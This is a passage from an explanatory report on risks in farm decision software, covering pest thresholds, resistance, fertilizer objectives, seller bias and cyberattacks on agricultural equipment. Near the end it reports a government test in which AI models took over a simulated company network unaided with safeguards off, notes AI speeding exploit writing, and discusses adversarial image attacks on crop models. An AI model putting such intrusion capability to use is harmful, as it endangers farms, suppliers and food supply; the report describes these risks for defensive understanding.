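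If farmers then abandon the crop, the next season can bring a shortage and higher prices. Economists call this cycle a cobweb. Farmers caused it long before they had software, by all responding to last year's prices. A program that recommends crops could make the cycle worse if it gave everyone the same price forecast and ignored how its own advice would affect prices.

The danger of many farms following the same advice depends on the decision and the market. The Iowa nitrogen tool N-FACT takes the maize price as an input, but this is fairly harmless because small changes in the nitrogen rate do not change the harvest much. Shared advice on which crop to grow is riskier because it can cause a glut. A glut is most likely to hurt growers of perishable vegetables who sell in one local market, since they cannot store or export the surplus.

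### Advice from language models

A chatbot writes a separate answer for each farmer, so a shared mistake is harder to spot than one in a text message sent to millions. Two neighbours may get answers that look different but contain the same false statement about a pest or a dose.

For now, chatbots reach fewer farmers than the monsoon messages do. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot answers over 8,000 queries a day, according to PIB, the government's press office. That is about 3 million a year, less than a tenth of the number of farmers who received the 2025 forecasts.

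PxD's agronomists use an assistant called PaddyAI to help write and translate advice, which farmers then receive as voice or text messages. A 2025 pilot served 57,592 coffee growers in the state of Karnataka. An agronomist can catch a mistake before it reaches farmers, a check that is missing when a chatbot answers them directly. But PxD uses the model because its agronomists could not write separate messages for thousands of groups of farmers by hand, and checking every message carefully would also take a lot of time.

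Tests that score one model at a time cannot show whether different models make the same mistakes. For instance, Singh's tests for an Indian advisory service measured how often its answers contained invented information. A farmer who wants a second opinion also needs to know whether another model would get the same question wrong.

Suppose two models each give bad advice on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and a farmer who asks both will usually see them disagree when one is wrong. If they give the same wrong answers to the same questions, their agreement will give the farmer false confidence. Researchers could measure this by asking several models the same local questions and counting the identical wrong answers. Shared errors seem most likely where little has been written about a crop or pest, or where many websites repeat an outdated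 recommendation. Wrong advice about pesticides could do lasting harm, because resistant pests gain an advantage when a whole district keeps using the same chemical.

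## What pest and crop software is told to maximise

Pest software often compares the cost of a pesticide treatment with the value of the crop it would save, on one farm in one season. Advice that is correct by this standard can still do lasting harm by breeding resistant pests or leaving the farmer with more weeds the next year. The software's objective is then misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something its users or society care about.

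In most trials, good pest software cuts spraying substantially without a clear loss of yield. Less spraying also eases some of the problems the software is not told to consider. Much less is known about whether companies that sell pesticides bias their software to increase sales.

### The break-even point

A farmer who finds caterpillars in a soybean field has to decide whether they will eat more than it costs to kill them. Entomologists use the economic injury level, the pest density at which the damage equals the cost of control. The farm economics site farmdoc daily gives the usual formula:

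economic injury level = C / (V × I × D × K)

- *C* is the cost of control per acre, including the insecticide and the work of spraying it.
- *V* is the value of the crop per bushel.
- *I* is the injury that a given number of insects causes, such as the share of leaf they eat.
- *D* is the yield lost for each unit of injury.
- *K* is the proportion of the injury that the treatment prevents, usually taken as the share of insects it kills.

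A teaching example from Plant Health Exchange applies this to corn earworm, a caterpillar that attacks soybeans. A scout sweeps a net through the crop 25 times and counts the larvae. Each larva caught means a loss of about 0.17 bushels an acre, a figure that combines I and D. If spraying costs $20 an acre and soybeans sell for $9 a bushel, the injury level is 20 / (9 × 0.17), or 13.1 larvae. The example leaves out K, which amounts to assuming the spray kills every larva. A spray that killed 80% would raise the level to 16.3, because the same $20 would save less of the crop.

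The crop price matters just as much. Doubling it from $6 to $12 a bushel halves the density the farmer can tolerate, from 19.6 larvae to 9.8. If a platform read market prices, a price spike could lower the limit overnight on every farm using it, leading to more spraying without any increase in insects.

The economic threshold, the pest density at which treatment should begin, is normally lower than the injury level because pests keep multiplying while the farmer prepares to treat. If the injury level is 13.1 larvae, the larvae increase by 10% a day and the sprayer can't reach the field for four days, the threshold is 13.1 / 1.1⁴, or about 8.9 larvae. By 1986, most entomologists considered such rules central to good pest control (Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley, *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, 1986).

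The numbers in the formula can be poor. *Integrated pest management strategies for cabbage stem flea beetle* traces the British threshold for spraying against a beetle whose larvae tunnel into oilseed rape. The threshold began at five larvae a plant, based on the cost of an older group of insecticides. Advisers later recalculated it for pyrethroids, which cost only £8 a hectare, and revised it again in 2007 because spraying had proved worthwhile at two larvae a plant. Cheap insecticide therefore justified more spraying. The review found few published studies that tested such thresholds against yields, and suggests that several countries may have adopted a neighbour's number. Rival programs that used the same number would share any error in it.

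### What the formula leaves out

Every term in the formula describes one farm in one season. Resistance, a pest's inherited ability to survive a pesticide that once killed it, builds up over several seasons, so the formula does not include the value of keeping an insecticide effective.

It also leaves out natural enemies. An insecticide can kill the predators and parasites that were controlling a second pest. If that pest then multiplies, the farmer has to spray again, but C includes only the first spray. *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks* reports outbreaks of this kind in watermelon fields.

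A farmer's pest control decisions can also harm other people. Bees that visit a sprayed field may belong to a beekeeper several miles away, and the crop they would have pollinated next may belong to someone else. Insects and drifting spray cross farm boundaries, so one farmer's decision changes the pests neighbours have to deal with.

Utah State University Extension's *Pest Management Decision-Making* notes that later work expanded the injury level concept to cover environmental and social concerns. One simple way to do this is to add the outside harm to C. If society put that harm at $10 an acre in the soybean example, C would rise from $20 to $30 and the injury level from 13.1 larvae to 19.6. But a farmer who left 18 larvae untreated would lose money, so few would choose the greener program unless someone paid them to.

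### How quickly resistance can spread

Suppose that one pest in a million is resistant to an insecticide, and that each spray kills 90% of the susceptible pests and none of the resistant ones. Each spray then raises the ratio of resistant to susceptible pests tenfold, so after six sprays the two groups are equal in size.

| Sprays so far | Resistant share of pests | Share killed by the next spray |
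|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 9% | 82% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% |
| 7 | 91% | 8% |

The first five sprays would seem to work normally, but two or three sprays later the product would be almost useless. Software that estimated K from past results would detect the decline no sooner than the farmer, because nearly all its data would come from years when the product still worked. When K fell, the formula would give a higher pest threshold for spraying, since spraying had become worse value. It would not account for the earlier sprays having caused the fall.

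Resistance spreads more slowly if some pests escape. Suppose half of them avoid each spray, perhaps in untreated fields, and then mix freely with the survivors. Now 55% of the susceptible pests survive each spray (the half that escaped and a tenth of the rest). The ratio of resistant to susceptible pests grows only 1.8-fold per spray, and resistant pests take about 23 sprays to reach half the population.

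These figures show the direction of the effect and don't predict how long any real insecticide will last. The example assumes that pest numbers recover between sprays and that resistant pests breed as fast as the others, although resistance often slows their breeding. It also assumes that resistance is complete and passes unchanged from parent to offspring. Many insects inherit two copies of each gene, and if both must carry resistance for the insect to survive, resistance spreads much more slowly while it is rare. Resistant pests arriving from elsewhere would speed up the spread.

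The places where pests escape are usually unplanned. One farmer sprays late, another uses a different chemical and a third does nothing. If a shared program tells all three to use the same product in the same week, most of those places disappear. If the share of pests that escape fell from half to a tenth, the 23 sprays would fall to about eight. The same applies to mites in beehives if all the beekeepers in an area use one treatment.

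A shared program can also slow resistance. Farms whose pests stay below the threshold don't spray, so susceptible pests survive there, and if the program halves the number of sprays each year, resistance takes twice as long to develop. The program does most harm when it recommends the same chemical to every farm. A program serving a whole district could instead rotate chemicals across it, which neighbours would struggle to organise themselves. But if it is told to maximise each farm's profit this season, it will tend to pick the cheapest effective product every time.

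Field evidence on this is scarce. In Florida, a program called the Strawberry Advisory System cut fungicide sprays against grey mould by about half and controlled the disease at least as well as calendar spraying. *Fungicide Resistance in Botrytis spp. and Regional Strategies for Its Management* predicts that this will delay resistance, but found no data on how the program affected resistant strains.

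### Cheaper spraying and next year's weeds

In the Arkansas soybean trial by Avent and colleagues, the spot sprayer's lowest sensitivity setting cost the least and was the only treatment under which weeds multiplied. A program told to minimise this year's spending would choose that setting. If the program also counted the cost of controlling the extra weeds later, it would probably choose the highest sensitivity.

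Missed weeds can either slow or speed up the evolution of resistance. Susceptible weeds that escape can breed with resistant ones and dilute their resistance genes, like the pests in untreated fields. But having more weeds makes it more likely that at least one is resistant. If one plant in a million is resistant, a 100-hectare farm with the trial's original weed density has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. At the density reached in the third year, the chance is about 68%. Missed weeds may also be too tall by the next treatment to get a lethal dose, and populations that repeatedly survive weak doses can evolve partial resistance.

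In principle, weeds could evolve to evade the camera as well. Centuries of hand weeding in rice paddies favoured a barnyard grass that looks like rice. Thousands of sprayers running the same image model would favour weeds with the same disguise everywhere. This evolution would probably take many years, and the manufacturer could retrain the model in the meantime.

### Trials of pest decision tools

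The evidence for decision tools is strongest for fungal diseases, where measuring the disease already visible in the field doesn't work well. *IPM Decisions Platform*, which describes a European website that hosts such tools, gives the example of leaf blotch in wheat. Early signs of the disease are a poor guide to the eventual damage, and by the time they are reliable it is too late to spray. The tools therefore use the weather to predict infection.

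Lázaro, Makowski and Vicent (2021), in *Decision support systems halve fungicide use compared to calendar-based strategies*, combined 80 experiments and found that these systems could cut the number of fungicide treatments by at least half without compromising disease control. In *Reducing the use of pesticides by 50%, an achievable goal*, an article for Springer Nature Communities, they explain that disease increased much more when they modelled halving the usual calendar sprays without such a system, so the benefit comes from better timing.

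A trial in northern Germany tested three tools on wheat at three sites from 2019 to 2021: a university model, a public advisory system and xarvio, a commercial product from the chemical company BASF. *Can Decision Support Systems Help Improve the Sustainable Use of Fungicides* reports that the tools cut fungicide use by up to 50% compared with spraying at fixed growth stages, with slightly worse disease control and no significant loss of yield. The fixed schedule was heavy, designed to keep the crop as healthy as possible, so farmers who already spray less would save less.

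Insect thresholds have also worked well, but counting insects takes time. On 24 German farms, thresholds reduced insecticide use in oilseed rape by 42% without a significant loss of yield, according to *Use of insect pest thresholds in oilseed rape and cereals*. The farmers spent 42 minutes a hectare each season monitoring that crop, or 70 hours for a 100-hectare field, and the savings often did not cover the cost of monitoring. The standard formula doesn't include this work in C. Camera traps that count insects automatically could therefore help more than a better threshold.

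The benefit also varies from year to year. *Managing insect and plant pathogen pests with organic and conventional pesticides* found that in 2022, when thrips were scarce, two insecticide applications controlled these tiny sap-feeding insects on onions as well as six did.

Other trials have found that fewer sprays can mean less fruit. In the watermelon study, plots sprayed at a threshold matched the yield of routinely sprayed ones in 2024 but had fewer and smaller fruit in 2023. Beetle numbers were high in 2023, and the researchers suspect that one late spray did part of the damage. They suggest lowering the threshold to two beetles a plant. Citrus growers have a harder problem because the Asian citrus psyllid, a small insect, spreads an incurable disease. *Economic injury levels for Asian citrus psyllid control in process oranges* compared monthly spraying with two thresholds over four seasons.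 At one site, monthly spraying gave 19 to 24% more harvest than threshold spraying in the second season and 13 to 25% more in the fourth, but there was no significant difference in the first. Monthly spraying also costs more, so a higher yield does not always mean a higher profit.

Many newer AI tools have weaker evidence behind them. *Forecasting severe grape downy mildew attacks using machine learning* estimates that Bordeaux growers could avoid more than half their treatments for the disease. This figure comes from applying the model's rule to past data and comparing the result with surveys of what growers sprayed, so no one has yet used the rule to make spraying decisions for a real crop.

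Two trials of image-based tools for maize compared them only with plots that got no fungicide. In *Artificial intelligence–Driven detection and decision support system for precision management*, disease incidence in 2023 was 3.2% on treated plots and 72.5% on untreated ones, and the treated plots yielded about three times as much grain. *Integrating deep learning and field validation into a decision support system* reports about 85% less disease over the season. Both results show that fungicide works, but the trials would have needed plots sprayed on an ordinary schedule to show that the software helps.

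### Nitrogen for yield, profit or clean water

The choice of objective can change a fertilizer recommendation even if the crop model is perfect. Suppose that N pounds of nitrogen an acre add 0.8N − 0.002N² bushels of maize. Maize sells for $4 a bushel, nitrogen costs 60 cents a pound, and each pound applied does 40 cents of damage to rivers and the climate. These numbers are invented, but the curve has a typical shape, with each extra pound adding less grain than the one before.

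| Objective | Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Extra maize (bu/acre) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest yield | 200 | 80.0 |
| Highest profit for the farmer | 162.5 | 77.2 |
| Highest profit after subtracting the damage | 137.5 | 72.2 |

A program that aims for the highest yield recommends 37.5 pounds more nitrogen per acre than the most profitable rate. The extra nitrogen costs $22.50 an acre, produces only $11.25 worth of maize, and adds nitrate to the river. Maximising profit instead would save the farmer money and reduce the nitrate, but the fertilizer seller would lose sales.

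Cutting the rate further, from 162.5 to 137.5 pounds, is harder because it costs the farmer $5, though it prevents $10 of damage. The Iowa tool N-FACT takes maize and nitrogen prices into account, so it can estimate the most profitable rate, but none of its inputs is a price for pollution. Farmers would have little reason to use a tool that included one unless a tax or payment made up the difference.

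The machine-learning models in the Moroccan study, which learned to imitate an existing service, took on whatever goal that service had.

### When the seller gives the advice

Like Bayer with FieldView, BASF both sells pesticides and owns software that can recommend them. A company in this position could increase its sales without giving advice that looked wrong. In the soybean example, lowering the threshold from 8.9 larvae to 8 would trigger a spray on every field with a count between the two, and no farmer could tell from one season's results that the threshold had changed.

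No published study seems to have measured whether seller-owned farm software recommends more pesticide than independent software. The German wheat trial came close by running xarvio beside two public tools, but it was designed to compare all three with routine spraying.

The best evidence on sellers' advice is about human advisers rather than software. Most Californian farmers rely on licensed pest advisers, the largest group of whom work for chemical retailers. The retailers' advisers inspect fields for free and earn commission on what they sell, while independent advisers charge a flat fee per hectare and sell nothing. *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025) compared pesticide use on about 592,000 crop-years from 2012 to 2021, where a crop-year is one crop in one field in one year. The study adjusted for differences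 in crop, county, year, field size, farm size and organic status.

Farmers whose advisers earned commission on sales used slightly less pesticide than those with independent advisers, and relied less on expensive products still under patent. The researchers also compared the two groups on ten major crops, using three measures of pesticide use for each. Farmers with commission-earning advisers used more pesticide in three of the 30 comparisons and less in 11, with no clear difference in the other 16.

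The exception was adjuvants, additives that help a spray spread or stick. The sellers' clients used 8.4% more of them, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California*, although the total weight applied was no higher. People in the trade told the researchers that profit margins are small on pesticides and much larger on adjuvants, so the only sign of bias appeared in the products where bias would be most profitable.

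This was not a randomised trial. Farmers chose their own advisers, and earlier surveys suggest that those who favour pesticides tend to choose sellers' advisers. That should have made the sellers look worse, so it can't easily explain why they looked slightly better. A bigger limitation for judging software is that the records cover what farmers sprayed, not what advisers recommended. Some farmers turn down sprays they think unnecessary, and all of them know that the adviser earns commission. Software that sent its recommendations straight to the sprayer would weaken this check on unnecessary spraying.

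Studies elsewhere have found that farmers' pest control differs with the source of their advice. In a Swiss survey of 733 fruit and wine farms, those that got information from pesticide sellers were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides against a fruit fly, while those that used public advice were 9–10% more likely to use nets, hygiene and other preventive measures (*Public and Private Extension Influence Pest-Control Strategies*, Agrarforschung Schweiz). *Does It Matter who Scouts?* (Lichtenberg and Berlind, 2005) found lower demand for pesticide among Maryland soybean growers whose scouts were trained by the public advisory service. In Ghana, Mali and Nigeria, farmers with private advisers used pesticides 41% more intensively (*Farmer advisory systems and pesticide use in legume-based systems in West Africa*), but pesticide use in much of Africa is so low that some of the extra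 use may have been worthwhile.

These findings may be compatible, because the studies compared different things. The Californian study compared sellers with independent advisers who also work for paying farmers, while the others compared private advice with public services, which often have a duty to promote prevention. The gap between private and public advice could come from what public services encourage as much as from what sellers recommend. If so, making software independent of pesticide companies would not be enough to reduce spraying, because an independent company would still design it to please farmers.

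Fear of blame may matter more than sales commission. In California, farms with in-house advisers tended to use more insecticide and fungicide, but not more herbicide. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest, tentatively, that these advisers spray as insurance, because insects and diseases can get out of control quickly and they could lose their jobs over a bad outbreak. A software company has a similar reason to be cautious, because thousands of customers might blame it for the same missed outbreak, while few would notice an unnecessary spray.

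France tried to remove the conflict of interest by barring companies that sold pesticides from advising farmers on their use from 2021. In *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*, a review for the National Assembly, Potier and Travert (2023) could not isolate the law's effect on pesticide use but thought it was small. Only two cooperatives had given up selling to keep advising, and many sellers went on giving advice orally.

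In August 2025 a new law lifted France's ban on pesticide sellers giving advice, the French Ministry of Agriculture has confirmed. The French Parliament's *LOI no 2025-794 du 11 août 2025* (2025) still forbids most pesticide manufacturers to give advice, and requires anyone else who gives it to do so in writing and bill for it separately. The law defines advice as any individualised recommendation to a user about applying pesticides. Read literally, that would include a field-specific recommendation from BASF's or Bayer's software, though the article on advice does not mention software.

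## Cyberattack and manipulation

A pesticide seller could slightly lower the spraying threshold in its crop advice software without customers noticing, and so could an intruder. There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this. Criminals regularly use cyberattacks to halt operations at businesses that farms buy from and sell to. Intruders have also interfered with equipment on individual farms, and researchers have found ways to control farm machines remotely, but there is no public record of a hacker stopping working tractors across a region.

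News reports often run these things together, and they did so in the most recent large case.

### The break-in at PTx

On 15 November 2026 AGCO, an American maker of tractors and combines, found that an outsider had broken into computers at PTx, its precision-farming business. It disclosed the break-in on 7 December in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Monitum OT's *AGCO reports cyberattack that has shut down its PTx farming system* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Record, describes PTx as a "flagship smart farming and autonomous system" that had been down since November. That description might lead a farmer to think tractors had stopped steering themselves.

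According to Wenk (2026), in *AGCO, metro Atlanta based agriculture giant, reports cybersecurity attack*, AGCO reported that an intruder had reached "certain business and manufacturing systems", that work had stopped at some PTx facilities, and that the company couldn't fill some orders. PTx's two brands are Precision Planting, which makes equipment for upgrading planters, sprayers and combines, and PTx Trimble, which sells steering, water-management and autonomy products. AGCO said it had no evidence so far that the attack had harmed the quality or safety of products already on the market.

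That is weaker than saying the products are safe, because AGCO also said it did not yet know the full scope of the incident. gHale's *Attack Shuts Down Precision Agriculture Technology Maker* (2026) omits the qualification and reports that quality and safety did not suffer. Xcelcor's *AGCO cyber attack* (2026) lists details the company did not disclose, including the kind of attack, the products and sites involved, and whether the intruder took personal data. AGCO believes it contained the intruder within PTx, but its statements don't establish whether the intruder reached the computers that prepare software for tractors, which is the important question for farmers.

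Some facilities were still not operating on 6 December, three weeks after AGCO detected the break-in. The company expects a material effect on its 2026 results, but hopes to recover much of the lost revenue as it fills the delayed orders.

The timing was fairly lucky for American maize growers, who mostly finish harvesting by mid-November and do not plant until April. Three weeks of disruption in spring would cover most of the planting period. A farmer whose steering controller broke in the first week might not get a replacement until the best planting dates had passed, though neighbours with working equipment could carry on. PTx products also fit other companies' tractors, so a shortage of parts would affect more than AGCO's customers.

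### Ransomware and the incident counts

AGCO has not said whether the attack involved ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Ransomware caused the best-known stoppages in the food business. In 2021 it shut a fifth of US beef-processing plants, and one company paid the criminals nearly $11 million, according to The Conversation. That year BlackMatter, a Russian-speaking group, also attacked NEW Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa, and claimed to have stolen its data.

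The cyberattack on meat processing caused shortages in the United States and other countries, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An attack on a grain cooperative is less likely to do so, because farmers with their own bins can store grain until the cooperative reopens, while cattle ready for slaughter must still be fed. The risk to the cooperative's members would be greater at harvest, when their bins fill up, than in midwinter.

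The main American count of such attacks comes from the Food and Ag-ISAC, a group through which companies share information about threats. Its *State of the Threat* (2026) records 295 ransomware incidents in food and agriculture in 2025, up 29% on the year before, and another 227 from January to July 2026, up 62% on the same months of 2025. The 62% figure may overstate the growth, because 80 of the 2025 incidents came in December, outside the months compared. The monthly average rose by about a third, from about 25 across all of 2025 to 32 in 2026.

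The group compiles its figures from public websites, members' reports, other industry groups and dark-web monitoring (The Record, 2025). Criminals name victims on dark-web sites to press them to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear in the count. Criminals may also exaggerate what they have done, and small farms are less likely than large companies to report an attack. The total covers food processors as well as growers, so it does not show how many farms lost working time.

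About 9% of Canadian farmers surveyed believe they have been victims of a cyberattack, according to a report by the accounting firm MNP cited in *Cybersecurity is now an important part of farming in Canada* (Deak, 2026). The true share is probably higher, because intruders try to stay hidden. But some farmers may have counted a fraudulent email, which would not disable a tractor.

Government records may not fill these gaps soon. GAO checked the US Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration against 16 legal requirements and found that they had not fully met five, all on sharing information or preparing for emergencies. Both agencies blamed a lack of money and staff. The Department of Agriculture disagreed with both recommendations GAO made to it.

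None of these counts would reliably include an intrusion in which someone changed data and left. Ransomware victims know they were attacked because the criminals demand money.

### Stopping machines in the field

After Russian troops stole farm machines in Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainians locked them remotely, IPM Newsroom reports. This is the clearest evidence that someone can disable farm equipment from a distance, but it does not show that an outsider could do so. An attacker would first have to take over an authorized user's account.

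Researchers have found weaknesses that could have given them similar access. In August 2021 an Australian known as Sick Codes presented flaws in the web services of Deere and Case IH. Root (2021), in *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29*, stresses that the flaws were in these services, not the tractors, but could still lead to control of the machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sick Codes reached a system that in effect gave him control of some equipment connected to Deere's Operations Center.

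A year later he took control of several Deere tractor models through the display in the cab. This was less of a threat to the food supply than his earlier discovery, because he had to alter the display's circuit boards (*6 Things Dealers Need to Know About the Recent John Deere Display*, 2022), and an attacker would need physical access to every tractor. A thief can stop a tractor more easily by taking its satellite receiver, and Morrison reports that such thefts are rising again.

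John Deere's *Building Digital Security into Autonomous Tractors* says the company set up a product security team in 2019. That was two years before Sick Codes presented the flaws in its web services. The company later began rewarding researchers who report flaws. Manufacturers have also invited college students to hack into their tractors. These programmes help companies fix weaknesses before criminals use them, but they don't show farmers how many remain.

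A steering kit that farmers add to their existing tractors, made by the Chinese company FJDynamics, had a flaw that could have affected many farms at once. According to Threatbeat, two researchers at the firm Limes Security gained access through the kit to connected tractors around the world, particularly in Asia and Europe. FJDynamics' *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability Remediation Report* (2025) lists 11 flaws and rates three as severe. One of the three was poor separation between customers on a central server, which allowed an outsider to locate connected devices and send them commands.

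FJDynamics set a deadline of 23 July 2025 for securing that server, which would protect every customer without any action by farmers. New versions of the tractor software were due on 28 July, but installing them took several steps, some of which needed a support engineer. The company did not publish how many tractors received the update, and it did not report any malicious use of the flaws.

Attackers have done more on livestock farms, where computers run the fans, feeders and milking robots. Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, told Deak that he had responded to two computer break-ins where the attackers threatened to kill chickens in one case and cattle in the other. He also described intruders from Russia and China taking control of farms' power systems. These accounts come from one expert and lack published details, but the threat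 to animals is plausible because chickens in a closed barn can die soon after the fans stop on a hot day.

Dehghantanha thinks the biggest blind spot is the remote access that suppliers use to repair barn equipment. It often stays on permanently, sometimes with a login that several people share, and nobody on the farm knows who can use it. If a supplier used the same login for many customers, one stolen password could give an attacker access to the equipment in all their barns.

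For crops, the worst scenarios are still conjecture. Santosh Pitla, who studies the security of autonomous machines at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, told IPM Newsroom that a hacker could drive an unprotected autonomous tractor onto a motorway or switch it off. A runaway tractor could kill people but would have little effect on the harvest. Switching off thousands of tractors during planting would have a large effect, as would jamming their satellite signals, which doesn't require hacking the tractors.

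### Changing the advice unnoticed

An attacker could also leave the machines running but change their instructions. GAO warns that crops could get too much or too little water, or the wrong fertilizer. Root imagines an attacker over-fertilizing a field, but neither source describes an actual case.

The nearest real cases involve the settings of storage equipment. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) reported that someone had changed the temperature and humidity levels at a grain-drying silo on a Canadian farm, which could have become dangerous if nobody had caught it in time. Carleton University says the incident shows that cyberattacks can have real consequences for food security. It shows that outsiders can reach a farm's controls, but one silo has no measurable effect on a country's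 food supply.

The 2026 attack on European supermarkets was far larger. GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026) reports that hackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of shops, spoiling food and causing fires. The attack showed that hackers can change physical settings at many food businesses. Crops are a harder target than freezers. Food can spoil within hours, but maize that gets too little nitrogen may take weeks to show it, which leaves time to correct the mistake if someone finds the cause.

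In greenhouses, software often controls the water, nutrients and light directly. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) proposes that an attacker could harm the plants with a schedule in which each setting looks normal on its own. An alarm that checks for unusual values would not go off, and the grower might blame the damage on disease or a poor batch of seedlings.

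The paper argues that the plant knowledge needed for such an attack is public for every major greenhouse crop. However, the proposed harm depends on the plants' variety, growth stage and any earlier stress. An attacker would need that information for each greenhouse, and a schedule that damaged one crop might not affect the one next door. Only a trial on living plants could show how often such an attack would work.

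An attacker can target an image model through the pictures it receives instead of breaking into the computer. Researchers have known for years that small changes to a picture, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a model misclassify it. One defence is to train the model on altered pictures too. *CottonLeafVision* (2026) tried this on a model that identifies cotton leaf diseases, using seven levels of alteration from none to 0.2. Accuracy was 98.3% with no alteration and between 98.8% and 99.1% at the other levels.

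The paper concludes that the model is resilient to noise in its input. But accuracy rose slightly as the alterations to the pictures grew, whereas a stronger attack should normally do more damage. Perhaps the alterations were too mild to cause errors, or the final score came from unaltered pictures. Either way, the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who studies it for weak points.

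Attackers face further difficulties outside the laboratory. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which is not about farming, notes that altered images can still fool a model after being printed and photographed. But systems that have to find objects in a scene are harder to fool than those that label a single picture, and it is difficult to keep an attack working in realistic conditions. An attack on a spot sprayer would also have to work despite dust, changing light, moving leaves and the speed of the machine. There seems to be no public test of such an attack on a sprayer working in a crop.

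Placing misleading objects in fields would also be a strange way to attack the food supply, because someone would have to do it in every field. Changing the image model before the manufacturer sends it out would reach every sprayer at once. The attacker would first have to get into the manufacturer's update system and past its checks, and there is no public case of this at a farm-equipment maker.

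### What limits an attacker

An attacker would struggle to do great harm to a crop without anyone noticing. Suppose an intruder cuts the nitrogen rate by 20% in the invented example, where the most profitable rate was 162.5 pounds an acre. The field yields about 7 bushels an acre less, or 3% of an average Illinois crop. After saving on fertilizer, the farmer is only about $8 an acre worse off and would probably not suspect anything, since the best rate in the Iowa trials changed by 55 pounds between 2024 and 2025. Even if half the country's maize got the altered rate, the national harvest would fall by less than 2%.

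Halving the fertilizer rate would reduce the yield by 25 bushels an acre, or about 12%. But the farmer would finish the field with half the fertilizer still in the tank, which could reveal the manipulation.

Some changes would do more harm than this example suggests. A sprayer that treated crop plants as weeds could kill them in one pass, although the driver would see dying rows within days and switch it off. Missed weeds do damage more slowly. If an intruder switched every sprayer to its lowest sensitivity, farmers might not see the problem in their accounts for years, as in the Arkansas trial, though they might notice it by walking through the field.

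Differences between farms also make an attacker's task harder. A cut in nitrogen that hurts one field may save money on another where the recommended rate was too high. Many farmers use the software only to keep records, or have an agronomist who checks the rates.

Because seasons are short, an attacker has to time an attack carefully. Stopping planters in January achieves nothing, and a company that detects the break-in over the winter has months to repair its systems. But everyone knows when planting starts, so a patient intruder can wait for it. The Food and Ag-ISAC reports that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves inside American critical infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. It also describes long-standing Chinese interest in seed and agricultural chemical research, so an intruder in a farm company's network may only be there to steal.

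Most attackers have little reason to alter crop advice secretly. Ransomware groups need the victim to know about the attack, and they usually break into whichever exposed system they find first. Only about 5% of the ransomware attacks that the Food and Ag-ISAC tracked in 2026 hit food and agriculture. Hacktivists, who attack to make a political point, want publicity. Secret manipulation would make more sense for a hostile government, or perhaps for someone betting on crop prices.

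### Cheaper break-ins

Skilled intruders used to be scarce and expensive, which protected farms and their suppliers, but AI is weakening that protection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, far less than an expert would charge for the work. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company may be harder to break into.

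The Food and Ag-ISAC sees a similar change. Code that demonstrates how to exploit a newly discovered flaw once took days to write, but AI can now help produce it in hours. Researchers are also finding more flaws, with about 66,000 public disclosures expected across all industries in 2026. Attackers used only about 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, so a company can fix the most dangerous ones first. But a grain handler can't stop its equipment mid-harvest to install an update, and some older controllers have no update.

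The institute's simulated network is more like the office and factory systems at PTx than a tractor. Its results are therefore most worrying for suppliers, and criminals already know how to disrupt suppliers' business for money. Taking over machines or changing recommendations would require further steps, though AI could help with those too. With access to a platform's records, a program might work out a different harmful change for each field, so the variety of farms would be less of an obstacle. The damage would still show in the crop eventually, and the attacker would still have to act in the right few weeks.

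Defenders can also use AI to sort through security alerts and spot an unusual download that an overworked employee would miss. Large equipment makers can afford to do this, but many small and mid-sized farms have nobody to read the alerts. Dehghantanha describes these farms as below a "cyber poverty line", dependent on machines they can't do without for a day and unable to pay for protection.

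## Managed pollination

Software matters much less for pollinating almonds than for planting maize. If every hive sensor and booking program failed in February, beekeepers could still truck their bees to the orchards and inspect the hives by hand. Their problem in 2025 was that colonies had died in January and they could not replace them.

### The yearly trip to California

California's almond growers need most of the managed honeybee colonies in the United States at the same time. West Coast Nut's *Economic Outlook and Other Considerations for the 2025 Almond Pollination Season* put demand for 2025 at 2.8 million colonies, compared with 2.7 million in the whole country at the start of 2024. That estimate may be slightly high, because growers have been removing orchards and planting self-fertile trees, which need fewer bees. RFD-TV's *Pollination Costs Shift Across Crop Regions in 2025* gives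 2.6 million colonies for 1.39 million acres, or nearly two per acre.

The hives start arriving in September, when northern states turn cold. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *California Apiary Inspection and Pest Exclusion Activity Report* counts 4,619 truckloads between 1 September 2025 and 15 March 2026, 39% of them from Idaho or North Dakota. Two-fifths of all loads came through the inspection station at Truckee, on Interstate 80, a mountain route that snow sometimes closes. Inspectors found pests or quarantine violations in about 3% of loads and turned back 20 trucks. After the bloom, most of the bees leave to pollinate other crops or make honey.

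A rental contract usually sets a price per hive, a delivery date and a minimum hive strength, which the trade measures in frames of bees. A frame is a removable panel of comb, and an inspector opens a sample of hives and counts the frames that bees cover. Contracts commonly require an average of about eight frames per hive. A grower who rents two such hives per acre gets about 16 frames per acre, and could get the same from 1.6 hives with ten frames each.

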